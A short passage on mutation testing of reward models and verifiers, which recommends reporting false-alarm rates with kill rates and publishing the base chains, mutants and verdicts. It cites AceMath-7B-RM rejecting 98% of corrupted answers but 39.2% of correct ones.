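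Even an excellent kill rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. One reward model in the review, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 98% of deliberately corrupted answers, but also 39.2% of correct ones.

If possible, the tester should also publish every base chain, mutant and verdict, and label each mutant with its base chain and operator. Someone whose model makes mostly omissions can then apply their own weights, group the mutants differently or resample the chains without running the verifier again.
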